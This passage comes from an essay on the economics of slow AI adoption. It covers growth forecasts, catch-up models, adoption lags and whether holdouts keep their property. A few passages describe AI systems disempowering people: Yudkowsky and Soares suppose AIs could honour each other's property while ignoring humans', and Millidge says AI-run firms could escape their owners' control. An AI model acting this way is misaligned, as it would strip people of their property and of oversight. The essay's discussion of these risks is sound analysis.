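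They also disagreed about how much bargaining power existing companies would have. Davidson argued that ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the leader's rival, and that governments could tax foreign-owned factories on their soil. The critic answered that a far more capable AI could find ways around a reluctant company, for instance by hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to switch customers. The critic added that European colonisers had built many factories, mines and railways on other people's land without the local population getting most of the benefit.

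The critic conceded that Israel was an unlikely leader. If Israel had 5% of the world's computing power for AI and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would probably catch up quickly. The critic also accepted that the leader would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up.

### Whether growth will accelerate at all

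The argument assumes that growth will speed up, which many economists doubt. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. When economists assumed that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median growth forecast for 2050 rose only to 3.5%. The disagreement among experts came mainly from different views of what such AI would do to the economy, and much less from views of how soon it would arrive.

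According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, economists gave this rapid scenario a 14% chance. In that scenario, their 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%. By comparison, output in Davidson's 14-year example doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. Some of the economists pointed out that power plants and data centres take years to build, that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

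The economist Benjamin Jones made a more detailed case in a review of Davidson's 2021 report, arguing that growth of 30% a year is "very unlikely" because the slowest parts of an economy hold back the rest. In 2018, an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Advances like this made food much cheaper, and farming shrank from about half of American output to a few per cent. People now spend more of their money on things that have improved slowly, such as medical care and travel. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not make trips across town faster.

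Jones and Davidson both estimated the effect by supposing that AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson got a fourfold increase in output. Davidson's result follows from a common formula for output, (½·a^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where a is the productivity of the automated tasks and ρ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another. Davidson used a ρ of −½, which makes the tasks poor substitutes. As a grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving (½)^−2, which is 4. In both calculations, output rises once and then stops rising unless AI moves on to the remaining tasks.

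Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks "weak links". He argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them, which delays the largest gains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to data on the American economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their finding that AI might raise output by 4% by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable only after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's scenarios vary widely, though. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest one, but argues for at least 30% on the grounds that automation will come sooner than they assume.

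Other economic models support Davidson's premise. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth, though automating research alone might not. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that explosive growth requires new technology to help researchers, and higher output to fund more research, strongly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one of their simulations, automating all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors sends growth towards infinity within six years. Weak links don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

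*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies several shortages that could slow such a loop. AI might lack the judgement for some parts of research, in which case human researchers would limit progress. Laboratories might also run short of data, or of computing power for training and experiments. More AI researchers would then add little until the missing input also grew.

Jones also expects workers and business owners who stand to lose from automation to resist it politically. Davidson replied that this resistance would have to succeed everywhere, because if just one region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, its output would grow explosively and it would come to dominate the world economy unless other regions followed. This applies the outgrowing argument to countries that are slow by choice, and it fails if weak links also hold back the permissive region.

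A leader could still outgrow the rest if growth never accelerated, but it would take much longer. Suppose a country with 25% of world output grew at 3.5% a year while everyone else grew at 2%. It would need about 75 years to reach half of the total and about 390 years to reach 99%, and it would have to keep its technology from spreading throughout.

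## The view that latecomers catch up

Davidson thought that copying would probably keep a leader from outgrowing the rest of the world unless the leader worked hard to prevent copying. Believers in catch-up growth start from this idea. They think a country that starts late loses some years of higher income but keeps its place in the world.

### Why a follower can grow faster

Followers save money because pioneers have already paid for the failed designs. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic case that latecomers can catch up in a 1952 essay on nineteenth-century Europe. He argued that backwardness had advantages, because late industrialisers such as Germany and Russia could borrow a large stock of existing technology and build the newest kinds of plant straight away. They also found substitutes for what Britain had built up slowly. Banks supplied much of German industry's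 capital, and in Russia, where banks were weaker, the state did so. Gerschenkron expected late industrialisation to come in a sudden spurt, faster the further behind a country had been, but only once the country had removed obstacles such as serfdom.

The advantage shrinks as a follower gets closer to the leader. Comin and Mestieri cite a 1997 model by the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, in which adopting a technology costs a country less when it has many others left to adopt. The country can start with the technologies that are easiest to copy, and each later one costs more.

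Suppose a follower has a fifth of the leader's income and closes 2% of the logarithmic gap each year. If the leader grows at 2% a year, the follower at first grows at about 5.2%. After 35 years it has about 45% of the leader's income, and its growth has slowed to 3.6%. Under this rule the follower keeps getting closer but never overtakes. To do so, it would need some further advantage, such as better institutions, or a leader that stopped growing before reaching the limits of technology.

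### How a lag in years becomes a gap in income

A leader growing at rate g has (1 + g)^D times the output of a follower D years behind. For a ten-year lag, this gives the earlier figures of about 1.2 at 2% growth and 5.2 at 18%.

Under the same formula, the gap shrinks when the leader slows down. Suppose the leader grows at 2% until year 0, at 18% for the next 30 years, and then at 2% again. The follower does the same ten years later.

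| Year | What is happening | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader speeds up to 18% | 1.2 |
| 5 | Leader at 18%, follower at 2% | 2.5 |
| 10 | Follower speeds up to 18% | 5.2 |
| 30 | Leader slows to 2% | 5.2 |
| 35 | Leader at 2%, follower at 18% | 2.5 |
| 40 | Follower slows to 2% | 1.2 |

Between years 30 and 40 the follower grows nine times as fast as the leader, although it is only repeating what the leader did. The gap in output eventually returns to its original size. But the leader was more than five times the follower's size for twenty years, and it may still own anything it bought, built or claimed in that time.

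A follower that wants to catch up while the leader is still growing fast has to reduce the number of years it is behind. To close a ten-year gap in ten years, it must cover two years of the leader's path every year. That means growing about 4% a year if the leader grows at 2%, as many countries have done, but about 39% if the leader grows at 18%. The designs may be no harder to copy at the higher rate, but the follower has to build power stations and factories at that pace.

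### Two centuries of lags

The best long-run evidence on how quickly followers copy comes from Comin and Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. They plotted the use of each technology against time and found the curves had similar shapes across countries. A curve further to the right meant the technology had arrived later, and a lower curve meant the country used it less, after allowing for income. This let them estimate delay and intensity of use separately.

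| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay from invention to arrival | Average intensity of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption delays have converged, as believers in catch-up would expect. Use has diverged, which is less encouraging, although computers and the internet did better than telephones and cars.

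Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the model, differences in how technology spread produced about 75% of the increase in this gap. They don't explain why use diverged, and they discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Even so, their results suggest that a follower can get a technology quite quickly and still fall further behind for a century.

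### A model of catching up with AI

Coefficient Giving's model of late AI adoption rests on a fixed lag of this kind. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the mathematics. An economy is a long list of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks, output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1−f)

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. While f is well below 1, extra machines add less and less, because people still have to do the other tasks. As f approaches 1, this limit disappears, and machines can produce more machines without waiting for anyone.

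Firms give a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a person. Machine costs fall steadily and tasks vary in difficulty, so f, the share of tasks automated, follows an S-curve. It rises slowly while only the easiest tasks are worth automating, quickly when machines reach the large group of moderately difficult tasks, and slowly again when only the hardest remain.

A poorer country follows the same curve D years later, where D = h × log₂(R). Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and R is the poorer country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs divided by the richer country's. Labour costs here mean the cost of getting a given amount of work done, which differs less between countries than wages do. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but also process fewer accounts in a year.

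In the central case, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. The 18% comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulation of full automation, and Latham-Proença doesn't claim it is a forecast. He took the ten-year lag for poorer countries partly from Comin and Mestieri. Slow adopters got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones about six to eight years after fast ones, and he added a few years to account for less intensive use.

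The income gap widens until year 25, when the poorer countries finish their own 15-year transition. By then, immediate adoption would have made them 4.95 times as rich as late adoption does. This is slightly below the 5.2 in the earlier calculation because it compares two possible futures for the same countries. Both include ordinary growth, so only the extra 16 percentage points from AI count towards the gap, which is e^(0.16 × 10).

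With these settings, average income in the poorer countries rises from $4,200 to roughly $22,000 over the 25 years, compared with roughly $108,000 if there were no delay. Coefficient Giving puts the present value of the income lost across 5.4 billion people at about $1.2 quadrillion, or roughly eleven years of current world output. It estimates that adopting a year sooner would be worth as much as saving 115 million lives.

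These totals depend heavily on the assumption of full automation. If machines eventually take over only three-quarters of the tasks that people do now, growth levels off at 12.1% and a ten-year lag produces a gap of about 2.7 times. If they take over half, growth reaches 7.7% and the gap is about 1.8 times.

The lag may also shrink when technology improves faster. In the model, a quicker fall in machine costs shortens the leader's transition and the follower's delay by the same proportion. If costs halved every 18 months, the leader would take about seven and a half years to automate and the follower would be five years behind. The final gap would be about 2.2 times. Latham-Proença therefore thinks it is hard to justify assuming both a very fast transition and a very long lag. This supports the catch-up view, but only for delays that cheaper machines can shorten. A country without reliable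 electricity could wait just as long as before.

### Whether the gap closes afterwards

Nothing in the model closes the gap after year 25. Coefficient Giving describes several ways things might continue. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap would stay at about five times. If the effect of AI fades, followers would draw closer, as they do in the last ten years of the table above. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap would grow without limit, and whoever is ahead could perhaps make the lead permanent.

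In the remaining scenario, poorer countries grow faster than the leading ones while growth is still high everywhere. Coefficient Giving hopes for this but doesn't expect it by default. Growth would have to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, but in the model most of AI's gains come from expensive machines that somebody owns and has to deliver.

Rasmus Andersen objected that many followers never complete the adoption curve, which would make all of this worse. He argued that the few countries that did catch up used low wages to break into export markets and invested their earnings in machinery. If AI and robots can do low-wage factory work, countries that are still poor may have no way to start catching up. Coefficient Giving accepts that a fixed lag is probably too optimistic.

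A permanently lower growth rate does more harm than a delay. If a follower's growth levelled off at 12.1% while the leader's stayed at 18%, the gap between them would double about every 12 years. No value of D can represent this, because a follower that is only late eventually reaches the leader's growth rate.

AI could help latecomers too. A firm in Nigeria that can't run a chemical plant today because it lacks chemical engineers might get the expertise from an AI system. Faster growth in rich countries would also increase demand for minerals, energy and tourism. Coefficient Giving thinks both effects are real but too weak to offset low wages, missing infrastructure and the high cost of machines.

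### How far behind followers are in AI

In the technology itself, latecomers are only months behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best closed AI models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January to late May 2026, they found the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better than the best open one. The gap averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap is six months.

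The true gap is probably larger than public tests show. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of how well models understand photographs of furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind.

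Even eight months is a short lag by the standards of economic history. In an economy growing at 18% a year, it would leave a follower behind by a factor of only 1.12. If output doubled every month, the factor would be 256. The lag in the formula is also the delay in putting a technology to productive use, and downloading a model is only the first step in doing that.

Generative AI use is spreading much less evenly than the models themselves. Microsoft estimates this use from activity on its own devices, adjusted for internet access and the other devices people use. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), the gap in use between developed and developing countries grew by 1.5 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, to about 12 points.

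A widening gap is weaker evidence against catch-up than it looks. If two groups of countries follow the same S-curve a few years apart, the gap between them widens while the leaders are on the steep part, then closes as the followers reach it. The gap would also widen at this stage if the followers were never going to catch up. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which describes Microsoft's method of measuring AI use and covers 147 economies, finds that use rises strongly with national income. It also finds that people in poorer countries who have internet access use AI enough to suggest that many others there would use it if they could.

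*Unlocking the Potential* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper on Sub-Saharan Africa, names much the same obstacles to adoption as the World Bank. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, add high costs to the list and find that AI has barely reached workplaces in poorer countries. Even with equal access, these countries might gain less from AI. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, points out that they have few of the knowledge-intensive services that AI can help most.

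Expected gains in poor countries are correspondingly modest. The IMF's high-adoption scenario for Sub-Saharan Africa, which Coefficient Giving cites, adds about 4% to the region's output over ten years. AI may not speed up the leaders' growth much either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. If AI raised a leader's growth from 2% to 2.5%, a country ten years behind would trail it by a factor of 1.28 instead of 1.22. Falling behind in AI would then be hard to distinguish from the ordinary difference between rich and poor countries.

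### The cost of adopting too fast

A latecomer may also avoid harm that the leader suffers. In 1913 and 1914, Henry Ford reorganised his Highland Park factory around a moving assembly line. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford more than doubled wages to keep workers. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of how the speed of automation affects workers.

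The model compares economies that end up equally automated but get there at different speeds. Workers who lose their jobs wait to retrain for other work. If a fraction i of workers eventually lose their jobs and adoption follows an S-curve with speed κ, job losses peak at iκ/4 of the workforce a year. With i at 40%, the peak is 2% a year at a speed of 0.2 and 4% at a speed of 0.4. The total number of displaced workers is the same, but at the higher speed more of them face long waits for retraining, give up and leave the workforce for good.

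Levy Yeyati concludes that the best speed for society is slower than the one firms choose, because a firm that automates doesn't bear the harm from the longer queues it creates. Better retraining raises the best speed. A slow adopter therefore has reason to expect a healthier labour market than its rival's, with more people in work. But the model can't show that slow adoption benefits a country overall when it competes with others, because it holds the final level of automation fixed and leaves out anything a rival might gain by finishing first.

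Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a different danger. A new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% initial chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year. The chance that a disaster will ever come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years.

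The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up later. When the potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology generally calls for slower adoption, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it.

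This supports caution for a single economy, because the model contains only one. A slow country with a faster neighbour could be even better off, because it could learn from the neighbour's experience without taking the same risk, as long as any disaster stayed within the neighbour's borders. But the neighbour would be growing in the meantime. If it grew one percentage point faster for 20 years, it would end up about 1.2 times the size of an economy that started at the same size and waited. If it grew at 18% and the other at 2% over the same period, it would end up about 18 times the size.

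Whether a country that waited can catch up depends on how much of the leader's path it has to repeat. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it, so an economy that adopts it in year 20 gets the year-20 version at once and loses only the extra output it gave up while waiting. In Coefficient Giving's model, a follower has to repeat the leader's whole path from the start.

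African countries skipped some of the usual steps when they overtook the United States in adopting digital payments. A country that decided to stop putting off AI could likewise download the latest open model the same day, but it would still have to build the power stations and robot factories that had taken the leader 20 years to build.

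## The view that slow adopters can keep what they already hold

Some slow adopters only want to keep their land, savings and way of life, and don't mind if the rest of the world grows far richer. On this view, they may end up with a tiny share of the world's wealth, but they need not lose anything they already own.

The slower economy in the earlier example could have kept every farm and factory it started with. But its neighbour ended up outspending it on defence by 44 to 1, so its own forces could hardly have protected them. Protection might instead come from a legal system that the neighbour also relied on, the high cost of conquest, a powerful ally or the neighbour's goodwill.

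### Sharing a legal system

Hanson argues for law in *Prefer Law to Values*, comparing life among machines far more capable than people to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees don't need to sell their skills, so they can tolerate neighbours whose values they find strange, as long as those neighbours respect property. If the machines settle their own disputes under the same law that protects people, Hanson expects people to live comfortably on their "retirement income" as owners of a small part of an enormous economy.

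The same reasoning applies to a slow adopter with investments in a faster country. That country's own firms need secure contracts, and a court that let someone seize the slow adopter's shares might alarm every other shareholder. But Hanson makes the shared law a condition of his argument and doesn't show that fast actors would have to extend it to anyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, think fast actors could easily leave others out of any system of property rights. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. It argues that two AI systems could respect each other's property and ignore people's. The systems might inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third system that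 both trusted, so they would have less need for a law that covered everyone. The supplement adds that people didn't respect the property of other human cultures until fairly recently.

Whether slow adopters keep their property therefore depends partly on how closely it is tied up with everyone else's. Someone who never uses AI but owns the same investment fund as millions of AI users would be hard to single out. A separate country of holdouts, with its own courts and land registry, would be much easier to treat as an exception.

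*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes strengthening these ties by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, and both would lose the gains from trade if they fought. The proposal works only while people can offer AI systems something worth buying.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the premise that a stronger party gains by seizing property if the property's value to that party, minus the cost of taking it, exceeds the value of what the present owner would produce with it. Suppose a farm is worth 100 to a fast actor, seizing it costs 30, and the farmer's crops are worth 80. Seizure would net only 70, so the fast actor does better by leaving the farm alone. If new technology raises the farm's value to 1,000 while the crops are still worth 80, seizure pays unless it costs more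 than 920. Law protects the farmer by keeping that cost high, and the cost has to rise as the fast actor finds better uses for the land.

### When capital changes form

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that secure property would be enough to keep its owners in control. He compares today's owners of capital with European landowners, who held most of the wealth and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years the landowners had become minor players, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

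Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, which earned far more than farmland. A landowner could have sold land to invest in industry, but would have struggled to buy a stake in every promising firm. Many industrialists started with a small loan and used their profits to expand, so outsiders had little chance to invest. Landowners were also poor judges of what a factory could earn. They knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus, but an industrialist who rented the same field kept much of the gain.

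Millidge expects AI to create new forms of capital in the same way, with AI systems as the newcomers. He thinks existing owners would capture less than half of the new value. Even if everyone who owned capital before each doubling of the economy together captured exactly half of the new value, the original owners would hold 75% of the total after one doubling and about 6% after ten. After ten doublings they would still be about 58 times richer, because the economy would be about 1,000 times larger.

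Millidge accepts that owners who invest well could become much richer while their share shrinks towards zero. His argument is therefore compatible with owners keeping what they hold, except where he says ownership may stop bringing control. Managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do. If AI systems ran companies too complicated for their owners to understand, the owners might keep legal title and dividends but have little say in what the companies did.

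### Owners who invest less or earn less

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion about shares without assuming that AI systems own anything. They argue that in the past the rich couldn't keep getting further ahead of everyone else just by saving, because extra machines are of little use without workers to run them. As machines became more plentiful, returns on capital fell and wages rose. Full automation would end this correction, since machines could run other machines.

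Wealth would then depend on how much people started with, how much they reinvested and what return they earned. The table shows four owners who each start with wealth of 1. The returns are invented for illustration.

| Owner | Annual return | Share of income reinvested | Fortune after 50 years | Share of combined wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient investor | 20% | 90% | 3,927 | 91.5% |
| Bigger spender | 20% | 60% | 289 | 6.7% |
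| Owner with poorer investments | 10% | 90% | 74 | 1.7% |
| Owner who spends all income | 20% | 0% | 1 | 0.02% |

No owner in the table has taken anything from another. The last owner has lived on income from the original fortune for 50 years and still has the entire fortune, which may be all that a slow adopter wants. But an owner who spends part of the original fortune ends up with smaller holdings as well as a smaller share, and without wages would have no easy way to earn back what was spent.

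Trammell and Patel expect small owners to earn less on what they own, as well as save less. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to automated production. The richest 1% own 54% of the shares in public companies that American households hold, while the poorest half own 1%. Private companies, which most small investors can't buy into, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

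The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel have described an extreme case (*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, 2026). Workers' share of income would fall to zero only if machines replaced people perfectly, or if returns stayed high enough to encourage more saving however much capital there was. Otherwise capital's share might rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. People with little capital could still live partly on wages.

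Albrecht also points out that rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so investors have to earn more just to replace them. Owners who hold on to old equipment are particularly at risk. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, they would retain less than 3% of their original value after ten years, even if the owner's legal rights remained perfectly secure. Farmland would hold its usefulness much better.

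In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion about shares follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but thinks the assumptions are unrealistic. They require the law to keep protecting property of any size, perhaps whole galaxies, after AI has transformed the world. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that if property were secure, he would gladly let others own galaxies in return for a long life and a thousand times his present wealth.

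### When conquest costs more than it yields

Legal rights would matter less to a slow adopter that could make its property too hard to seize. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* assumes that star systems could be defended this way about a million years from now. An invader would have to use a lot of resources to send ships between stars, and the defenders could draw on the resources of a whole system. Even a moderately developed system could defend itself with far fewer resources than an attack would require. The first settlers could then keep their system indefinitely, even after faster rivals had passed them by.

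In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) describes another advantage for the defenders. He assumes they can turn matter into energy, so they could scatter their resources before an invader captured them. Suppose a system holds 100 units of resources and an invasion uses up 20. An invader that captured everything would gain 80 units. If the defenders destroyed nine-tenths first, the invader would lose 10.

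This threat protects the defenders only if the invader believes they would carry it out. An invader might demand a tenth of the defenders' resources in return for leaving them alone, and defenders who would otherwise lose everything might agree. Sandberg also acknowledges that an invader might want something other than resources.

Fear could be such a motive. The philosopher Phil Torres argues in a 2018 article for Nautilus that settling space could make war more likely. People on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop different cultures, until they could barely understand or trust each other. Each group would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would take its weapons as evidence that it planned to attack. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

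Torres doubts that a government could prevent this across interstellar distances. A message to the planet Gliese 581 d takes about 20 years, and police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. He also doubts that threats of retaliation would work. With billions of civilisations in range, the victim might not know who had attacked, and a powerful enough weapon might leave no one to retaliate. A civilisation might therefore strike first to remove a possible danger. The victim could not prevent such an attack by destroying its own resources, because the attacker would not be trying to take them.

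In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that Torres projects human aggression onto beings that may no longer have it. Aggression came from natural selection, and minds that can copy and redesign themselves might lose it. Ćirković also thinks defenders would have much better information and supply lines than an invader. Anyone who wanted resources could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere, and a movement that wanted to spread its beliefs could do so by radio, using fewer resources.

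Torres fears weapons that could destroy a galaxy, which Ćirković dismisses as fantasy. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would require converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy and would take tens of millions of years. This answers the most extreme version of Torres's argument well, but it doesn't rule out a weapon that could destroy one inhabited planet. Hanson, who shares Ćirković's view of conquest, accepts that weapons for destroying settled systems from a distance might be cheap.

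A slow adopter that is still behind can't count on having the defender's advantage, because the arguments for that advantage don't cover large gaps in technology. Ćirković says defenders would have the advantage unless the two sides' technology was hugely unequal, which he considers very unlikely between human groups. Hanson and Sandberg assume that both sides already have access to nearly all feasible technology. Hanson also writes that while growth near Earth remains rapid, richer and more advanced forces sent later could overrun settlers who defied the centre.

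Defence that takes few resources is therefore more likely to protect a civilisation that settled slowly but eventually obtained the same technology as its rivals than one that held out against it. It offers even less protection to a slow country on Earth, where rivals are close by and some states have lost their independence to stronger neighbours since 1816.

### Living under a protector

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have kept their way of life without matching anyone's weapons. They restrict technology to protect their religion and communities, and most travel by horse and buggy. They are pacifists, but they don't need to defend their own farms because they live inside the world's strongest military power. American law has also accommodated some of their customs. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could end their children's formal schooling after eighth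 grade, at about age 14.

The Amish population is growing much faster than the society around it. More than 380,000 Amish people lived in North America in 2024, according to WVXU's *Your new neighbors may drive a buggy* (2024), and the Amish population of the United States had doubled since 2000. Families have six or seven children on average, and nearly 90% of those children join the church as adults. The population doubles about every 20 years, which implies that it had passed 400,000 by 2026. The Young Center produces the standard estimates, and its *Amish Population Profile, 2026* leaves out related groups that drive cars.

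When land runs short, a few Amish households leave to start a new settlement. The Young Center's *Amish Population in the United States by State and County, 2026* lists a settlement of about 20 people that began in Clanton, Alabama, in 2025. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that Amish people are living in Mexico for the first time in roughly a century.

The Amish show that a group can restrict technology without shrinking. Their share of the American population has grown, though it is still only about one person in 900. They are less economically independent than their customs suggest. Farming used to support most families, but since the 1980s rising land prices and the difficulty of earning a living from a small farm have pushed many into metalworking, furniture-making and other small businesses. WVXU reports that in many places only a minority of families now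 farm.

Such growth might not bring the same influence in a fully automated economy. Trammell and Patel argue that if nearly all income came from capital, large families would have to divide their capital among more heirs. Suppose every Amish couple had six children, who all married within the group. Each new couple would inherit a sixth of the wealth of each spouse's parents, or a third of what one older couple had owned. For each couple to be as rich as its parents, the group's wealth would have to triple every generation, or grow by about 4.5% a year if a generation is 25 years. Returns might well be higher than that, but the group would have to reinvest enough of them. Trammell and Patel add that if governments capped inequality, high birth rates could again determine which groups had the most influence in the future.

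Protection also depends on a protector that is strong, tolerant and likely to stay that way. The Amish have not had to help the United States keep up with its rivals, because other Americans adopt the technology its defence requires. A whole country of holdouts would need a foreign protector, and if everyone held back, there would be no protector. If the protector fell behind, the people it sheltered could lose their security even if their own way of life had not changed.

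### Goodwill when it costs little

A fast actor might leave its slow neighbours alone simply because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, a civilisation that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet to its inhabitants. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about people whose work no longer has any value. In a world that rich, charity or a very small tax could support everyone in great comfort.

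Yudkowsky replies that no one spares something just because doing so means giving up very little. A billionaire doesn't hand money to a stranger just because the sum is a tiny fraction of his fortune. If a fast actor has no concern at all for its slow neighbours, it will use even a billionth of the available energy for something else. The argument that it would spare them because it would give up so little works only if it has at least a slight wish for them to survive.

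Where that wish exists, competition would take an extremely long time to remove it if the amount given is tiny. If the group in the earlier example that spent a tenth of its earnings on enjoyment had instead given away a billionth, it would have fallen behind its rival by only about one part in 20 million after 100 periods.

The behavior of human governments gives some reason to expect that people who fall behind would get some help. Millidge thinks people would keep political power on Earth for longer than economic power. He notes that welfare states have tended to grow, so governments might share some of the new wealth with people who no longer contribute to the economy. But this is evidence about people helping fellow citizens, and it is weaker evidence about how a fast country would treat a slow one, or how an AI system would treat people.

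How much a fast actor gives up by leaving its slow neighbours alone also depends on timing. Before it has spread into space, they may own much of the land and minerals it needs, so leaving them alone would be a substantial sacrifice. Slow adopters would need goodwill most during this early period, well before the Earth became a negligible part of what the fast actor could use.

### Absorption by consent

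A slow adopter can also lose its holdings without anyone violating its rights. Suppose it earns 10 a year from a mine that would earn a faster rival 100. Both sides gain if the rival leases the mine for 50 a year. If the rival buys the mine outright, the slow adopter may still end up better off by investing the money well, but if it spends the money, it loses both the mine and the income.

Foreign purchases of land and natural resources are already common. Trammell and Patel cite the economist Thomas Piketty's estimate that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources. A foreign owner still has to obey local laws and pay local taxes, so the government keeps its authority over a mine after it is sold. But individual owners may sell land that the community would rather keep, and each sale can look harmless by itself.

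Dependence can weaken a government even when it keeps the power to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment in the other. In Trammell and Patel's example, the country with lower taxes has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at an interest rate of 5%, and after no more than a year at 100%. A slow country that relied on foreign machines might therefore be unable to set its own taxes without losing those machines.

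Even the Amish depend on the society around them for more than protection. The Los Angeles Times' *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (2026) describes them trading with their neighbours at a large outdoor market and using outside clinics. They also rely on others to make the measles vaccine, though they can choose whether to accept it. Vaccination rates among the Amish have long been low, and Pennsylvania has had more than 1,350 measles cases this year, over a third in the county with the largest Amish population. One organisation's clinics have given about 450 measles vaccinations in Amish and conservative Mennonite communities.

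A slow adopter may also lose its young adults, one at a time, to a faster society that offers higher incomes, better medicine or more freedom. A group that gains no converts keeps its numbers only if the average couple has at least two children who stay. With six or seven children per couple, the Amish could keep their numbers even if only a third of their children joined the church. A group that averaged two children per couple and kept 90% of them would shrink by half in less than seven generations.

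Many rich countries have fewer than two children per couple and would need immigrants to replace those who left. A government could try to stop people from leaving, but it would then be restricting its own citizens to protect its way of life. If it let them go, the country might keep all its land and still have hardly anyone left who wanted to live slowly.

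## The view that rivals can agree to go slowly

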